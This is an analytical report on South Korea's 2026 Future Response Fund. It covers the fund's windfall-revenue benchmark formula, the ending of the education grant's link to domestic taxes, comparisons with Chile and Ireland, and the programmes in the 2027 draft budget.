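By late August, when politicians were discussing a fund of about 100 trillion won, the opposition's criticism had shifted to parliamentary control. The Democratic Party called the fund a reservoir for stabilising the public finances, while the People Power Party called it a reservoir for getting round the Assembly (신 (2026), in *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지”*). On 24 August Woo Jae-jun, a member of the People Power Party's leadership, called it a "slush fund" set up without the Assembly's approval (Financial News' *Woo Jae-jun criticizes the government’s 100 trillion won Future Response Fund* (2026)). This was not literally true, because the Assembly had to pass the fund's law and its yearly spending plan. The stronger objection was about what officials could change after the vote under the looser rules for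 state funds.

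## The rule for paying into and drawing on the fund

The Ministry of Planning and Budget published the design of the Future Fund on 21 August 2026, and the government sent the bill to the Assembly in early September, along with the 2027 budget. The design uses a benchmark, an estimate of what domestic taxes would bring in if they had kept growing at their average rate. Tax revenue above the benchmark goes into the fund, and the government can withdraw money when revenue falls below it.

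### The formula

The benchmark grows at the average annual rate of actual domestic tax receipts over the past ten years, according to Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026). The government compares it with the domestic taxes forecast in next year's budget. As a formula:

- Benchmark = base revenue × (1 + average growth rate)ⁿ, where n is the number of years since the base year
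- Payment into the fund = forecast − benchmark, if the forecast is higher
- Possible withdrawal = benchmark − forecast, if the forecast is lower

In an invented example, domestic taxes bring in 350 trillion won in the base year, and the average growth rate is 5 percent. The chip boom then lifts revenue far above the trend and ends two years later.

| Trillion won (invented) | Benchmark | Forecast | Fund |
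|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 350 × 1.05 = 367.5 | 520 | 152.5 paid in |
| Year 3 | 350 × 1.05³ = 405.2 | 390 | 15.2 taken out |

Tax revenue drops by 130 trillion won between the two years, but the amount available to the ordinary budget rises from 367.5 trillion to 405.2 trillion won. Vice budget minister Cho Yong-beom compared the fund to a dam, according to Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026).

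The fund suits a temporary windfall, but the ministry defines windfall revenue more broadly. Its definition covers revenue that rises above the trend because of "structural economic changes" as well as large swings such as an industrial supercycle, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). A structural change may be permanent, but the formula treats it like a temporary boom. If AI has permanently raised the chipmakers' profits, the government could keep diverting what has become normal revenue into the fund until the benchmark rises to match it.

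### Which taxes count, and from which year

Jun says the benchmark is based on "national" tax revenue, but the ministry defines it in terms of domestic taxes. Reuters, citing the ministry's press release, also refers to domestic tax receipts. Domestic taxes made up about 89 percent of all national taxes from 2022 to 2024.

The base year is less clear, because the definition gives a growth rate but no starting point. A few days before the announcement, The Asia Business Daily's *Will the Future Response Fund Exceed 100 Trillion Won* applied 6.1 percent growth to the 368 trillion won of domestic taxes in the 2026 supplementary budget, which gave a benchmark of about 390 trillion won for 2027.

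The 6.1 percent growth rate looks right. Domestic taxes brought in 182.0 trillion won in 2015, and ten years of growth at that rate would take them to 329 trillion in 2025. That is 88 percent of the national taxes the state collected in 2025, close to the usual share for domestic taxes.

The newspaper expected payments into the fund of only 60 to 85 trillion won, because the official forecast for national taxes in 2027 was then just over 500 trillion. Two weeks later the government expected about 200 trillion more than in the original 2026 budget, as 이 (2026), in *최소 160조원대 ‘거대’ 미래대응기금 신설… “재정 저수지로 활용할 것*, reported for Segye Ilbo. With that forecast, the same method gives a much larger sum:

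| Step | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| National taxes in 2027 (390.2 in the original 2026 budget, plus about 200) | 590.2 |
| Domestic taxes, at 93 percent of the total, as in the first half of 2026 | 548.9 |
| Benchmark (368 × 1.061) | 390.4 |
| Payment into the fund | 158.5 |

The draft budget gave the fund 162.3 trillion won (about $122 billion). That total included some savings from the education grant reform, so the above-trend revenue was slightly lower. The inputs are too imprecise to expect such a close match, since each percentage point of the domestic share changes the payment by about 6 trillion won. If domestic taxes accounted for all the growth since the supplementary budget, their share would be 92 percent and the payment about 152 trillion won.

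If the benchmark started from actual 2025 receipts, it would be only about 370 trillion won, and the payment would be more than 170 trillion, larger than the entire draft fund. The 2026 supplementary budget is therefore the likelier base for the first year. The base the government will use for 2028 is less clear, and that choice could affect the payment more than the growth rate does.

### The other sources of money

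Besides above-trend revenue, the fund can receive:

- Above-budget revenue, or part of it.
- Whatever remains of the year-end surplus after the payments that the law puts first.
- Returns on the reserve. At an assumed 3 percent, a reserve of 100 trillion won would earn 3 trillion a year.
- Savings from the education grant reform, which go into the account for education and talent.

On 30 September the finance ministry raised its estimate of 2026 national tax revenue to 478.6 trillion won, 63.2 trillion more than in the supplementary budget. Only the domestic part of the excess, 56.2 trillion won, was available for the fund, according to *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은* (김, 2026), an analysis for the Herald Business newspaper.

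The formula does not determine how much of this money the fund receives. By December, above-budget revenue had helped raise the fund to its final 201.5 trillion won (임, 2026, *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*). That was 39.2 trillion more than in the draft, equal to about 70 percent of the 56.2 trillion available.

### One management account and four programme accounts

The bill divides the fund into a general management account (총괄계정) and the four programme accounts, for youth, growth industries, regions, and education and talent. The management account is used to oversee the fund's money as a whole, and the programme accounts pay for projects. EconoTimes' *South Korea Plans Future Fund for Semiconductor-Related Tax Revenue* calls the management account a "general account", but it is separate from the state's main budget, which has the same name.

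The September draft split the 162.3 trillion won as follows:

| Use | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Spending from the programme accounts in 2027 | 45.4 |
| Money held back within the programme accounts | 7.5 |
| Reduction in new government bonds | 12.5 |
| Remaining reserve | 96.9 |

Published figures for the reserve differ because some leave out the 7.5 trillion won held back in the programme accounts. Including that money, the reserve is 104.4 trillion won, or 64 percent of the draft fund.

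Each ministry submits a yearly plan for the fund money it wants to use, and a fund management council decides the main questions. Some money can stay unspent for longer than in the ordinary budget. Under the bill, certain 2027 subsidies from the regional account could be paid as late as 2029.

The government will choose an agency to manage the reserve. The bill allows the money to be deposited with financial institutions or invested in assets such as shares and bonds. 김 points out that a fund that has to sell shares quickly may take a loss. Korean shares would be a particularly poor choice for this reserve, because a chip slump would probably push down the stock market and tax revenue together. Cash and short-term bonds would earn less but hold their value when the government needed the money.

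### Taking money out

Withdrawals are at the government's discretion. Jun writes that the government "could" draw on the fund if revenue falls below the benchmark. The bill permits transfers to other state accounts and funds in order to stabilise the public finances. Kim argued in October that the Assembly still had to examine when money should be withdrawn. According to Financial News, the government also wants to use the fund without a supplementary budget whenever "policy needs" arise.

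The government already plans to draw on the fund in 2027 for purposes other than covering a shortfall. Domestic taxes should exceed the benchmark by more than 150 trillion won that year, but the government will use 12.5 trillion won from the fund to sell fewer bonds. It also decided to use the fund's savings to cover the net 4.1 trillion won that the Assembly added to the budget. Borrowing less may be a good use of the money, but a stabilisation fund is supposed to prevent windfalls from covering extra spending in a boom.

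The government is also free not to draw on the fund in a bad year. It could borrow instead and keep the money for projects it has already promised to regions or companies. In early October, a review for the Assembly's finance committee warned that the fund's revenue was unstable, while the government's discretion was wide and parliament's control weak, Segye Ilbo reported.

An automatic rule would make it harder to spend the reserve in good years or hoard it in bad ones. But the rule would work only as well as its benchmark, and a bad benchmark could empty the fund.

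### What a boom does to later benchmarks

A boom year can raise later benchmarks because it becomes part of the ten-year record. In the invented example, suppose domestic taxes had grown by 5 percent a year before the boom and then really did reach 520 trillion won in Year 1. By the time officials prepare the budget for Year 3, average growth over the latest ten years has jumped from 5 to 8.7 percent. The benchmark rises even more if they also use the boom year as the new base:

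| Method (invented example) | Benchmark for Year 3 | Possible withdrawal if the forecast is 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Base of 350, growth of 5 percent | 405.2 | 15.2 |
| Base of 350, growth of 8.7 percent | 449.6 | 59.6 |
| Base of 520, growth of 8.7 percent | 614.5 | 224.5 |

The last withdrawal would be larger than the 152.5 trillion won paid in during Year 1. If the benchmark is set as though the boom were normal, an ordinary year looks like a severe shortfall in tax revenue.

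The opposite problem arises if the boom continues. If the government moves the base forward each year, the 2028 calculation would start from the roughly 549 trillion won of domestic taxes expected in 2027. Even at the old growth rate, the benchmark would be about 582 trillion won. Revenue could then stay at its record level without the fund receiving any above-trend revenue, and all the extra tax would go into the ordinary budget. Keeping the 2026 base would avoid this, though the growth rate would still rise as boom years entered the average.

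Breeze in Busan's *Can Korea Turn a Semiconductor Tax Boom Into the Next Growth Cycle?* (2026) tested two ways of estimating the trend in actual domestic tax receipts. The endpoint method uses the growth between the first and last years of the period. The log-linear method fits a constant growth rate to all the years, so the last year has less influence.

| Trend value (trillion won) | 2024 | 2025 |
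|---|---|---|
| Endpoint method | 409.1 | 346.0 |
| Log-linear method | 372.4 | 389.4 |
| Difference | 36.8 | 43.4 |

The endpoint benchmark fell by 63 trillion won in a single year, probably because its last year moved from 2022, when domestic taxes brought in a record 352.3 trillion, to 2023, when they brought in 306.1 trillion. The fitted trend rose by only 17 trillion. This exercise tested methods and did not reconstruct the official benchmark, but the ministry's average growth rate will have the same weakness if it depends mainly on the first and last years.

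The test also gives a rough idea of how long the reserve might last. 김 calculates that the planned reserve of 104.4 trillion won is 1.2 times the combined tax shortfalls of 2023 and 2024, which came to 87.2 trillion. Those shortfalls are measured against each year's budget, but the Future Fund's formula compares revenue with its trend. Domestic taxes in 2024 came to 298.3 trillion won, which was 74 trillion below the fitted trend and 111 trillion below the endpoint trend. On the endpoint measure, filling the gap for 2024 alone would have taken more than the whole reserve.

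### When the forecast is wrong

If the forecast is too high, the government assigns too much to the fund and leaves the ordinary budget short. It can take the money back if ministries have not spent it.

A forecast that is too low causes less trouble, because the government can still save the rest of the windfall when it arrives as above-budget revenue. Cautious forecasts therefore protect the ordinary budget, but they leave more of the windfall outside the formula.

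South Korea's recent forecasts have missed in both directions:

| National taxes (trillion won) | Original budget | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400.5 | 344.1 | −56.4 |
| 2024 | 367.3 | 336.5 | −30.8 |
| 2025 | 382.4 | 373.9 | −8.5 |
| 2026 (September estimate) | 390.2 | 478.6 | +88.4 |

The 2023 shortfall was 14 percent of budgeted revenue. A shortfall of the same proportion in 2027 would be about 83 trillion won, equal to half of the draft fund or four-fifths of its planned reserve. The fund could cover that once, in its first year, but would then have little left for the slump that had presumably caused the shortfall.

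### Chile and Ireland

Chile has a similar problem with copper, which provides the state with revenue from mining taxes and the profits of its own mining company. Since 2001 its governments have planned spending around the revenue they would receive if copper sold at its long-term price and the economy ran at its normal level. Outside experts provide the long-term estimates, including the average copper price they expect over the next ten years. Chile saves when actual revenue is higher and can draw on its savings when revenue is lower. In 2009, during the global financial crisis, it took about $9 billion from its stabilisation fund.

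Chile's experts base their estimate on forecasts, so a single boom year need not change it much. South Korea's benchmark is based on past receipts, which leaves less room for wishful thinking but lets one boom distort the next benchmark. Breeze in Busan draws the lesson from Chile that a benchmark with such large consequences needs continuing independent scrutiny. Chile's rule also guides the whole budget, whereas the Future Fund's formula only decides where some of the tax goes first, so a South Korean government could follow it perfectly and still borrow heavily for other spending.

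Ireland's windfall is more like South Korea's, because it comes from the profits of a few companies. Three corporate groups paid 46 percent of Irish corporate tax in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from a court case involving Apple. That year Ireland created two funds, which 김 describes in detail.

The Future Ireland Fund saves for long-term costs such as those of an ageing population. The state pays in 0.8 percent of GDP each year from 2024 to 2035, although it can pay less if its finances worsen badly. It cannot withdraw anything before 2041. The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund supports public spending in a downturn and can also pay for certain environmental projects from 2026 to 2030. The Future Ireland Fund invests heavily in shares, while the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund mostly holds cash and safe bonds.

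Ireland's payments into the Future Ireland Fund depend on GDP, so the government does not need to calculate how much of each year's tax is a windfall. But the payments do not grow much when the windfall does. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent watchdog, calculated in June 2026 that the government's plans would save only about one in every six euros of corporate tax. Without the windfall, Ireland would run a deficit of about €11 billion in 2026.

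South Korea plans to save far more at the start. The reserve in its September draft equals about 18 percent of all the national taxes it expects in 2027, not just of corporate tax. But no part of that reserve has an earliest withdrawal date like Ireland's, which is 2041, and the same fund has to pay for new projects and cover future shortfalls.

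## The change to school and local government grants

Under the old grant rules, about 40 percent of any windfall went to schools and local governments. The government forecast 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue for 2027, 임 reports. Schools would have received about 33 trillion won of that and local governments about 30.5 trillion, leaving 95 trillion for the Future Fund. The government had to change both grants to save more.

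### Two ministries bargain over the education grant

On 8 July, three days after the presidential office announced the fund, planning and budget minister Park Hong-keun and education minister Choi Kyo-jin clashed at a public debate. Park wanted to end the automatic share, while Choi opposed any reduction (최 and 김 (2026), in *76兆 교육교부금 개편 격돌… "자동배분 손질" "축소 안돼"*). Without reform, the education grant would rise from about 76 trillion won in 2026 to nearly 100 trillion in 2027, compared with 81 trillion if it grew at its 20-year trend (김 and 안 (2026), in *교부금 손 안 대면 내년 100조 육박…개편안 8월말 윤곽 나올 듯*).

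By mid-August the education ministry had accepted the end of the link, The Asia Business Daily reported. In return, it asked for a clause in the law guaranteeing as much money each year as the old 20.79 percent would have provided. That would in effect have restored the link, and Park's ministry refused. The compromise was to cut the link but keep the total from falling, even as pupil numbers decline, according to *교육교부금 내국세 연동 54년 만에 폐지 수순...학생 줄어도 총액은 안 줄인다* (오, 2026).

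### The August proposal

The government announced the changes to both grants on 21 August, along with the fund's design. The education grant would follow nominal economic growth, which includes inflation, and the size of the school-age population. If the formula produced a smaller grant than the year before, the Future Fund and the treasury would make up the difference, 이데일리 reported.

The local government grant would keep its rate of 19.24 percent, but the rate would apply only to the revenue left after the government sets money aside for the fund, as Jun explains. In a boom, that remainder is roughly the benchmark. The 2027 benchmark is about 390 trillion won, so the grant would be about 75 trillion. The same rate applied to the 368 trillion won of domestic taxes in the 2026 supplementary budget gives about 71 trillion. Local governments would therefore still get a normal increase, but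 no share of the above-trend revenue.

Local governments would have less protection in a slump than schools. If domestic taxes fell below the benchmark, the local government grant would shrink because it would be 19.24 percent of a smaller sum. A transfer from the fund to the general account would not automatically raise the grant, because the transfer is not a tax. Local governments could therefore miss most of the extra revenue from a boom and still lose revenue in a slump. The fund's regional account will return some of the money, but it will go to projects in the ministries' plans.

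### The new education formula

The Asia Business Daily gave the details a few days before the announcement. The formula uses average nominal growth over three years and 35 percent of the change in the school-age population. It amounts to roughly this:

New grant = previous grant × (1 + *g* + 0.35 × *p*)

Here *g* is the average growth rate and *p* the change in the number of school-age children, which is negative when the number falls. For 2027 the newspaper expected the formula to raise the grant by 5.1 percent:

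76.4 trillion won × 1.051 = 80.3 trillion won

The starting figure, 76.4 trillion, was the grant in the 2026 supplementary budget. Based on tax forecasts at the time, the old rule would have produced a grant of about 100 trillion, so the reform would have saved about 20 trillion.

The ministries had first discussed a weight of 40 percent for pupil numbers, and 35 percent was not yet final when the newspaper reported it. If the number of children falls by 3 percent, a 40 percent weight cuts the grant's growth by 1.2 percentage points and a 35 percent weight cuts it by 1.05. On a grant of 76.4 trillion won, the difference is about 0.1 trillion won a year, far less than schools lost from ending the link.

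If the economy grows by 4 percent a year in nominal terms while the number of children falls by 3 percent, the grant rises by 2.95 percent and the money per child by about 6 percent. The grant shrinks as a share of the economy. With the same fall in the number of children, the floor would take effect only if average nominal growth dropped below 1.05 percent.

The draft budget of 1 September put the 2027 grant at 78.9 trillion won (about $59 billion), according to 이 (2026), in *3세 반까지 무상교육·보육 확대…새 산식 첫 교육교부금 78.9조[2027년 예산안]*. That is 1.4 trillion less than in the August calculation. The increase from 76.4 trillion is now 3.2 percent instead of 5.1, so the inputs, the weight or the starting figure must have changed in the second half of August.

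The government and educators disagreed about how much the grant was growing. The government put the increase at 10.1 percent and educators put it at 3.2 percent, according to *정부는 10.1%·교육계는 3.2%…교부금 산정 기준 논란* (오, 2026). The government compared the new grant with the original 2026 budget, while educators added the money schools received through the supplementary budget to that baseline. Both calculations are correct, but the lower figure is closer to the change schools will notice.

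The forecast for domestic taxes had also risen sharply. The Gyeongnam education office, which runs schools in a southeastern province, put the 2027 grant at about 14.7 percent of domestic taxes, Busan Ilbo reported. If the grant of 78.9 trillion won is 14.7 percent, the old share of 20.79 percent would have been about 112 trillion won. On that estimate, the reform saves the state about 33 trillion won in 2027, well above the 20 trillion won expected in August.

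### The case for reform

Park argued on television on 26 July that the link dated from the 1970s, when about a million children were born each year (뉴스토마토's *박홍근 "교육교부금 20.79% 연동 깰 것…조만간 법안 발의"* (2026)). Roughly a quarter as many are born now. Under the old rule, the number of pupils did not affect the total. Park promised to keep investing in schools in line with the long-term trend.

The money was also hard to move to other kinds of education. The grant was on course to exceed 15 million won per school pupil in 2026, while the state's special account for higher and lifelong education provided 8.68 million won per university student, according to 이데일리's *1인당 정부지원 예산…초중고생 1500만 vs 대학생 868만* (2026). The comparison leaves out tuition fees, which give universities another source of income, but it still shows why the government wanted to spend some of the schools' share on universities, early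 childhood education and adult learning.

Another complaint was waste. An education office that suddenly receives a large sum has a reason to spend it quickly on things that need no permanent staff. 이데일리 reported that in June the government was already planning compulsory performance reviews of how offices used the grant, and that critics pointed to the indiscriminate distribution of digital devices to pupils. Reviews could have reduced such waste without ending the link, but they would not have stopped the grant from jumping by tens of billions of dollars in a chip boom.

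### The objections

From July, the elected superintendents who head the regional education offices opposed the change. They warned that a formula based on pupil numbers would shrink school budgets and amount to giving up on the education of the future, according to 이데일리.

Their best practical argument was that a school's costs do not fall in proportion to its pupil numbers. A class that shrinks from 25 pupils to 20 still needs a teacher, a heated room and a bus. The education office of North Jeolla Province, a largely rural region, feared that smaller grants would force more village schools to merge or close and drive families away, iNews24 reported. The office also said schools were taking on more work, including meals, after-school care, emotional support and special education.

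The formula partly addresses this objection. A 10 percent fall in the number of children takes only 3.5 percentage points off the grant's growth, and the floor keeps the national total from falling in won. However, individual provinces and village schools can still lose funding, and the floor does not rise with wages and prices.

North Jeolla's superintendent, Cheon Ho-seong, also appealed to Article 31 of the Constitution, which guarantees the autonomy, professionalism and political neutrality of education. Cheon said the fixed share upheld these principles by keeping school budgets stable through any national difficulty. But the revenue from that share, 20.79 percent of domestic taxes, fell by 9.6 trillion won in the tax slump of 2023 alone.

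The argument about autonomy is stronger than the one about stability. Under the old rule, education offices automatically received a share of any windfall and decided how to spend it on schools. They must now rely on the ministries that plan the fund's spending. A coalition of 254 education groups, including the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations, therefore demanded that the fund also pay for primary and secondary schools.

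Park replied on 21 August that there would be "absolutely no reduction in the education budget for our children". This is true of the national grant when compared with the 2026 budget, even after the supplementary budget, but not when compared with what the grant would have been under the old law. In 2027 the fund's education and talent account will spend about 9 trillion won, some of it outside schools, which will make up only part of the difference.

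On 25 August superintendents from across the country held an emergency press conference at the Assembly. The Assembly had not yet changed the law when the cabinet approved the draft budget a week later. The superintendents objected that the budget already assumed the reform, 이데일리 reported.

### The superintendents' counter-proposal

In November, 21 former superintendents publicly backed a compromise from the national council of superintendents. 장 (2026), in *역대 교육감 21명 “교육재정 흔들지 말라”… 상생안 수용 촉구*, describes how it would have worked:

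- The grant would remain 20.79 percent of domestic taxes.
- If it rose by more than 5 percent in a year, schools would give up two-thirds of the increase above 5 percent for national investment.
- If it fell by more than 5 percent, the state would cover one-third of the fall beyond 5 percent.

Under the old rule, schools would receive about 112 trillion won in 2027. Under the new rule, a 5 percent increase on 76.4 trillion would bring the grant to 80.2 trillion, and schools would also keep one-third of the remaining 31.4 trillion. They would receive about 91 trillion in total, and about 21 trillion would go to the state.

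The ranking of the three rules reverses in a slump. The table below applies them to 2027 and to the fall in domestic taxes between 2022 and 2023, when the grant would have started from 73.2 trillion won. The figures exclude later settlements.

| Education grant (trillion won) | Boom, 2027 | Slump, 2023 tax receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Old link | 111.6 | 63.6 |
| Superintendents' compromise | 90.7 | 65.6 |
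| New formula | 78.9 | At least 73.2 |

The compromise would have given schools 12 trillion won more in 2027 than the government's plan, but much less protection in a year like 2023. Schools could in principle have saved some of the money from good years to cover the bad ones. Under the new formula, the central government does the saving and decides how to use the savings.

The former superintendents said the government's plan would reduce the 2027 grant by about 31 trillion won, which is close to the gap of 33 trillion calculated above. That reduction is relative to what schools would receive in 2027 under the old rule, not to what they received in 2026.

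### What the Assembly enacted

On 2 December the main parties agreed to pass the government's version with the budget, while education groups protested that it would damage school finance, according to *교육계 반발 속… 교부금 55년 만에 내국세 연동 폐지 수순* (박, 2026). The Assembly passed the amended education grant act the same day, ending the link to domestic taxes after more than half a century.

Two days later the Gyeongnam office said its initial budget for 2027 was about 300 billion won larger than the initial one for 2026, but about 400 billion won smaller than the final 2026 budget, which included supplementary money. A floor under the national grant therefore does not guarantee that each office's budget will grow every year. Gyeongnam expected money to be tight after it had paid for wages, school running costs and higher prices, and it wanted lasting funding for new tasks such as school safety and extra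 kitchen staff. Its superintendent, Kwon Soon-ki, promised to protect the money that schools need.

The local government grant's percentage did not change. The size of the fund suggests that the August rule also remained in place for above-trend revenue in 2027. If local governments had received 19.24 percent of that revenue, the fund would have been about 30 trillion won smaller, unless the state had found the money elsewhere. But the Assembly treated the above-budget revenue of 2026 differently.

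### Who received the above-budget revenue of 2026

After the vote, 임 reported how the government would divide the 56.2 trillion won in above-budget domestic taxes:

| Use | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Lower government borrowing | 5.0 |
| Local government grant | 10.8 |
| Future Fund, at most | 40.4 |
| Total | 56.2 |

The local governments' 10.8 trillion won is 19.24 percent of the full 56.2 trillion, including the part that goes into the fund. The August rule would have excluded money set aside for the fund from this calculation. The People Power Party listed the "restoration" of 10 trillion won of local government grant among its gains from the budget talks, 조 reports. This is presumably the same money, so local governments seem to be getting it because of a political bargain as well as the percentage that remained in their law.

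The same calculation for schools gives 11.7 trillion won, or about $8.8 billion. The former superintendents had asked in November for a legal guarantee that schools would receive this sum, but the published division does not include it. 임 gives no reason. The most likely explanation is that the government proposed no further supplementary budget in the autumn, and the 20.79 percent link will be gone by the year-end settlement in 2027. The Gyeongnam office also warned that the reform would change how schools obtain extra money from supplementary budgets and settlements.

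The 40.4 trillion won is a maximum, because the government still has to cover shortfalls in other accounts and funds. A payment to schools could in principle come out of it, but the fund grew by 39.2 trillion won between the draft and the final budget, which leaves little room for a payment of 11.7 trillion won.

The loss could last longer than a year. With the missing 11.7 trillion won, the 2026 grant would have been 88.1 trillion, well above the 78.9 trillion planned for 2027. The new formula and its floor start from the smaller grant in the supplementary budget, so schools lose the extra money for 2026 and later grants are calculated from a lower base.

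## The September 2026 budget and what the fund would pay for

The cabinet approved the draft 2027 budget on 1 September 2026. Total spending was 820.9 trillion won (about $616 billion), 12.8 percent more than in the original 2026 budget and the fastest rise on record, according to *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* (김, 2026). The government expected revenue to grow faster, by 30.4 percent to 880.8 trillion won, as reported in *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year* (Financial News, 2026).

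The government also counted 108 trillion won of savings. It abolished some 2,100 programmes, more than a tenth of the total, and cut 38.6 trillion won of discretionary spending, which no existing law requires. Another 32 trillion won came from the education grant reform, though this is an increase schools will not receive rather than a cut to their current funding.

The total of 820.9 trillion won appears to include the 45.4 trillion that the Future Fund will spend on programmes. The Ministry of Education counts its fund projects as part of its own spending in its statement on the draft budget (교육부, 2026). Without the fund's programmes, state spending would still rise by about 6.5 percent. Financial News added the whole fund to total spending to get a "fiscal capacity" of nearly 1,000 trillion won, which probably counts the 45.4 trillion twice.

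### Why the published splits differ

Newspapers divided the draft fund of 162.3 trillion won between programmes and reserve in different ways, depending on where they put the 7.5 trillion held back in the programme accounts and the 12.5 trillion for reducing new borrowing:

- **45.4, 12.5 and 104.4 trillion.** The reserve includes the money held back, and the reduction in borrowing stands on its own.
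- **53 and 109 trillion.** The 7.5 trillion counts as programme money, which makes 52.9 trillion, and the 12.5 trillion counts as reserve, which makes 109.4 trillion.
- **45.4 and 116.9 trillion.** Everything that the programmes do not spend counts as reserve.

The split into 53 and 109 trillion is the most misleading because it overstates both what projects would receive in 2027 and what would be left for later years.

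Financial News gives the draft amounts for the four accounts, including the 7.5 trillion won held back:

| Programme account | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Youth | 13.3 |
| Growth industries | 14.2 |
| Regions | 15.3 |
| Education and talent | 10.1 |
| Total | 52.9 |

The plans below are those of the September draft, before the fund grew to its final size.

### Young people and families

The largest new item in the youth account is 1.4 trillion won for "universal" public rental housing, a name that suggests the homes are not only for the poorest households. Another 400 billion won would help young people get a first job. The Ministry of Employment and Labor also made first-time employment a priority of its larger youth budget, according to Money Today's *Ministry of Employment and Labor Increases Youth Budget by 1 Trillion Won* (2026).

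The fund would also take over and enlarge a savings scheme for young people, in which the state adds a percentage of whatever they deposit. For savers on preferential terms, that percentage would rise from 12 to 15. Young people who take a job at a small or medium-sized company outside the capital region would get 25 percent. The government would also drop the income limits, which would open the scheme to people who could have saved without help.

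Several other payments to individuals and families are older than the fund. 임 and 이 (2026), in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*, compare four of the fund's programmes with their 2026 budgets:

| Billion won | Who gets it | 2026 | 2027 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child allowance | Families with children | 2,482 | 2,927 |
| Youth savings | Young savers | 745 | 1,701 |
| Rural basic income | Residents of selected counties | 234 | 1,166 |
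| Youth rent support | Young tenants | 130 | 232 |
| Total | | 3,591 | 6,026 |

About 60 percent of the 2027 money for these four programmes only matches what the state budgeted for them in 2026. The child allowance is the clearest example of an existing programme moved into the fund. The government would raise it to 200,000 won ($150) a month, or as much as 300,000 in some regions, and extend it in stages to children up to the age of 12, but its budget would grow by only 18 percent.

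The fund would also spend 698 billion won on payments for births and 166 billion on payments for marriages. Another 147 billion would go into a savings scheme for children, and 793 billion into a pass for cultural and sports activities for people aged 19 to 34.

Press totals for these "cash-like" programmes differ because reporters counted different ones. 임 and 이 counted seven programmes worth 7.0 trillion won. Financial News' *6 Trillion Won in Cash-Like Support Programs Included in Future Response Fund* (2026) included the culture pass but left out both savings schemes. Together the two lists contain eight programmes worth 7.8 trillion won, or 17 percent of the fund's programme spending.

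The fund is only part of what the government plans to spend on young people. The budget ministry put the whole youth budget for 2027 at 43.3 trillion won, up 53.5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils 2027 budget plan to support youths at different life stages* (2026). The youth account equals less than a third of that. In an example from the ministry, one person could receive up to 195.82 million won (about $147,000) by age 34. Few people are likely to get the full amount, because it combines help with births, childcare, savings, education, housing and jobs.

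### AI, power and water

The largest named item in the growth account is 4.7 trillion won for advanced South Korean AI models. It would pay for data, specialist training and 10,000 GPUs, the processors used to build and run such models. Financial News lists the item as new, but 임 and 이 found that the main programme for AI computing already had 2.1 trillion won in 2026 and would get 4.3 trillion in 2027. Much of the 4.7 trillion would therefore probably expand existing work.

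The smaller AI items look newer. One would provide 300 billion won for AI models for manufacturing that learn from tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of skilled workers. Another 300 billion would support the companies around AI data centres, and a programme called "AI for All" would get 250 billion.

The draft contains a new item of 100 billion won for water for the chip plants at the southwestern site. In another new item, the fund would invest 500 billion won in shares of KEPCO, the state-controlled electricity company, presumably to help it pay for power lines.

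These sums are small compared with the rest of the support for chips. The draft budget sets aside 2.1 trillion won for power, water and industrial sites. Even if that figure includes both fund items, they make up less than a third of it. The government planned a separate special account of 2.6 trillion won for the chip industry. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) puts total spending on AI and the three megaprojects at 21.3 trillion won. The ordinary budget and the special account would therefore pay for most of the site preparation, and a fall in the fund's income would not by itself stop the work.

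Some of the growth account has little to do with new technology. It includes 500 billion won for a fund to revive stalled property developments whose builders had borrowed against the projects' expected income. Finishing these projects may help the construction industry and the banks that lent to it, but it is hard to see how it prepares the country for when the chip boom ends.

### Grants and basic income for the regions

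The regional account is the largest of the four. It includes 3.5 trillion won of "regional future growth support grants" and 1.5 trillion for multipurpose centres that offer everyday services. Financial News lists both as new, along with smaller items such as 20 billion won for trials of AI in farming and 15 billion to support hotel construction.

The regional account contains half of what local governments would have received from the 2027 windfall under the old grant rule, and they cannot spend it as freely as the grants. Many of its projects are funded by subsidies, which a local government must use for a particular purpose and return if it does not spend them in time. A budget ministry official told the news agency Yonhap that building work often starts late because of design problems or complaints about the site. The bill's longer spending period is meant to allow for such delays.

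Places far from Seoul should benefit more than others. The ministries were developing an index that combines distance from the capital, the risk of population loss and local economic conditions. KDI reports that they planned to use it from the 2027 budget onwards. The higher child allowance in some regions follows the same idea.

The rural basic income also favours shrinking areas. Every resident of a participating county receives 150,000 won a month in vouchers to spend at local businesses. The programme predates the fund. The draft would extend it from 17 to 35 counties and raise the state's share of the cost from 40 to 50 percent. Those two changes would multiply the state's bill by about 2.6, but the programme's budget would grow fivefold, so the 2026 money presumably covered fewer counties or only part of the year.

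At 1.8 million won per person per year, half of it from the state, the draft's 1.17 trillion won is enough for about 1.3 million people. The fund brings provinces and counties income, but they have to find the other 1.17 trillion won themselves.

### Universities and nurseries

The education and talent account is partly funded by its own source. The government promised that 20.79 percent of domestic taxes up to the trend would still go to education and talent. Schools get part of that money through the new grant, and the account gets the rest. The account's share should be about 3.8 trillion won in 2027, which is the difference between the draft fund's 162.3 trillion won and the 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue. The other 6.3 trillion won in the account presumably comes from the windfall.

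The Ministry of Education would spend 4.9 trillion won from the account, and other ministries would spend most of the rest. Its list marks each programme as new or existing. These are the largest, apart from a 552 billion won programme for cooperation between universities and industry:

| Programme | Who gets it | Billion won | Ministry's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform of flagship national universities | Leading universities outside Seoul | 794 | Existing |
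| "Future talent growth" money | 21 regional national universities | 691 | New |
| Science and engineering research | University researchers | 647 | Existing |
| Laboratories at private universities | About 40 universities and colleges | 600 | New |
| More staff per child | Nursery classes for children aged 0 and 1 | 527 | Partly new |
| First-career internships | 60,000 students | 465 | New |
| Regional scholarships | About 70,000 students | 328 | New |

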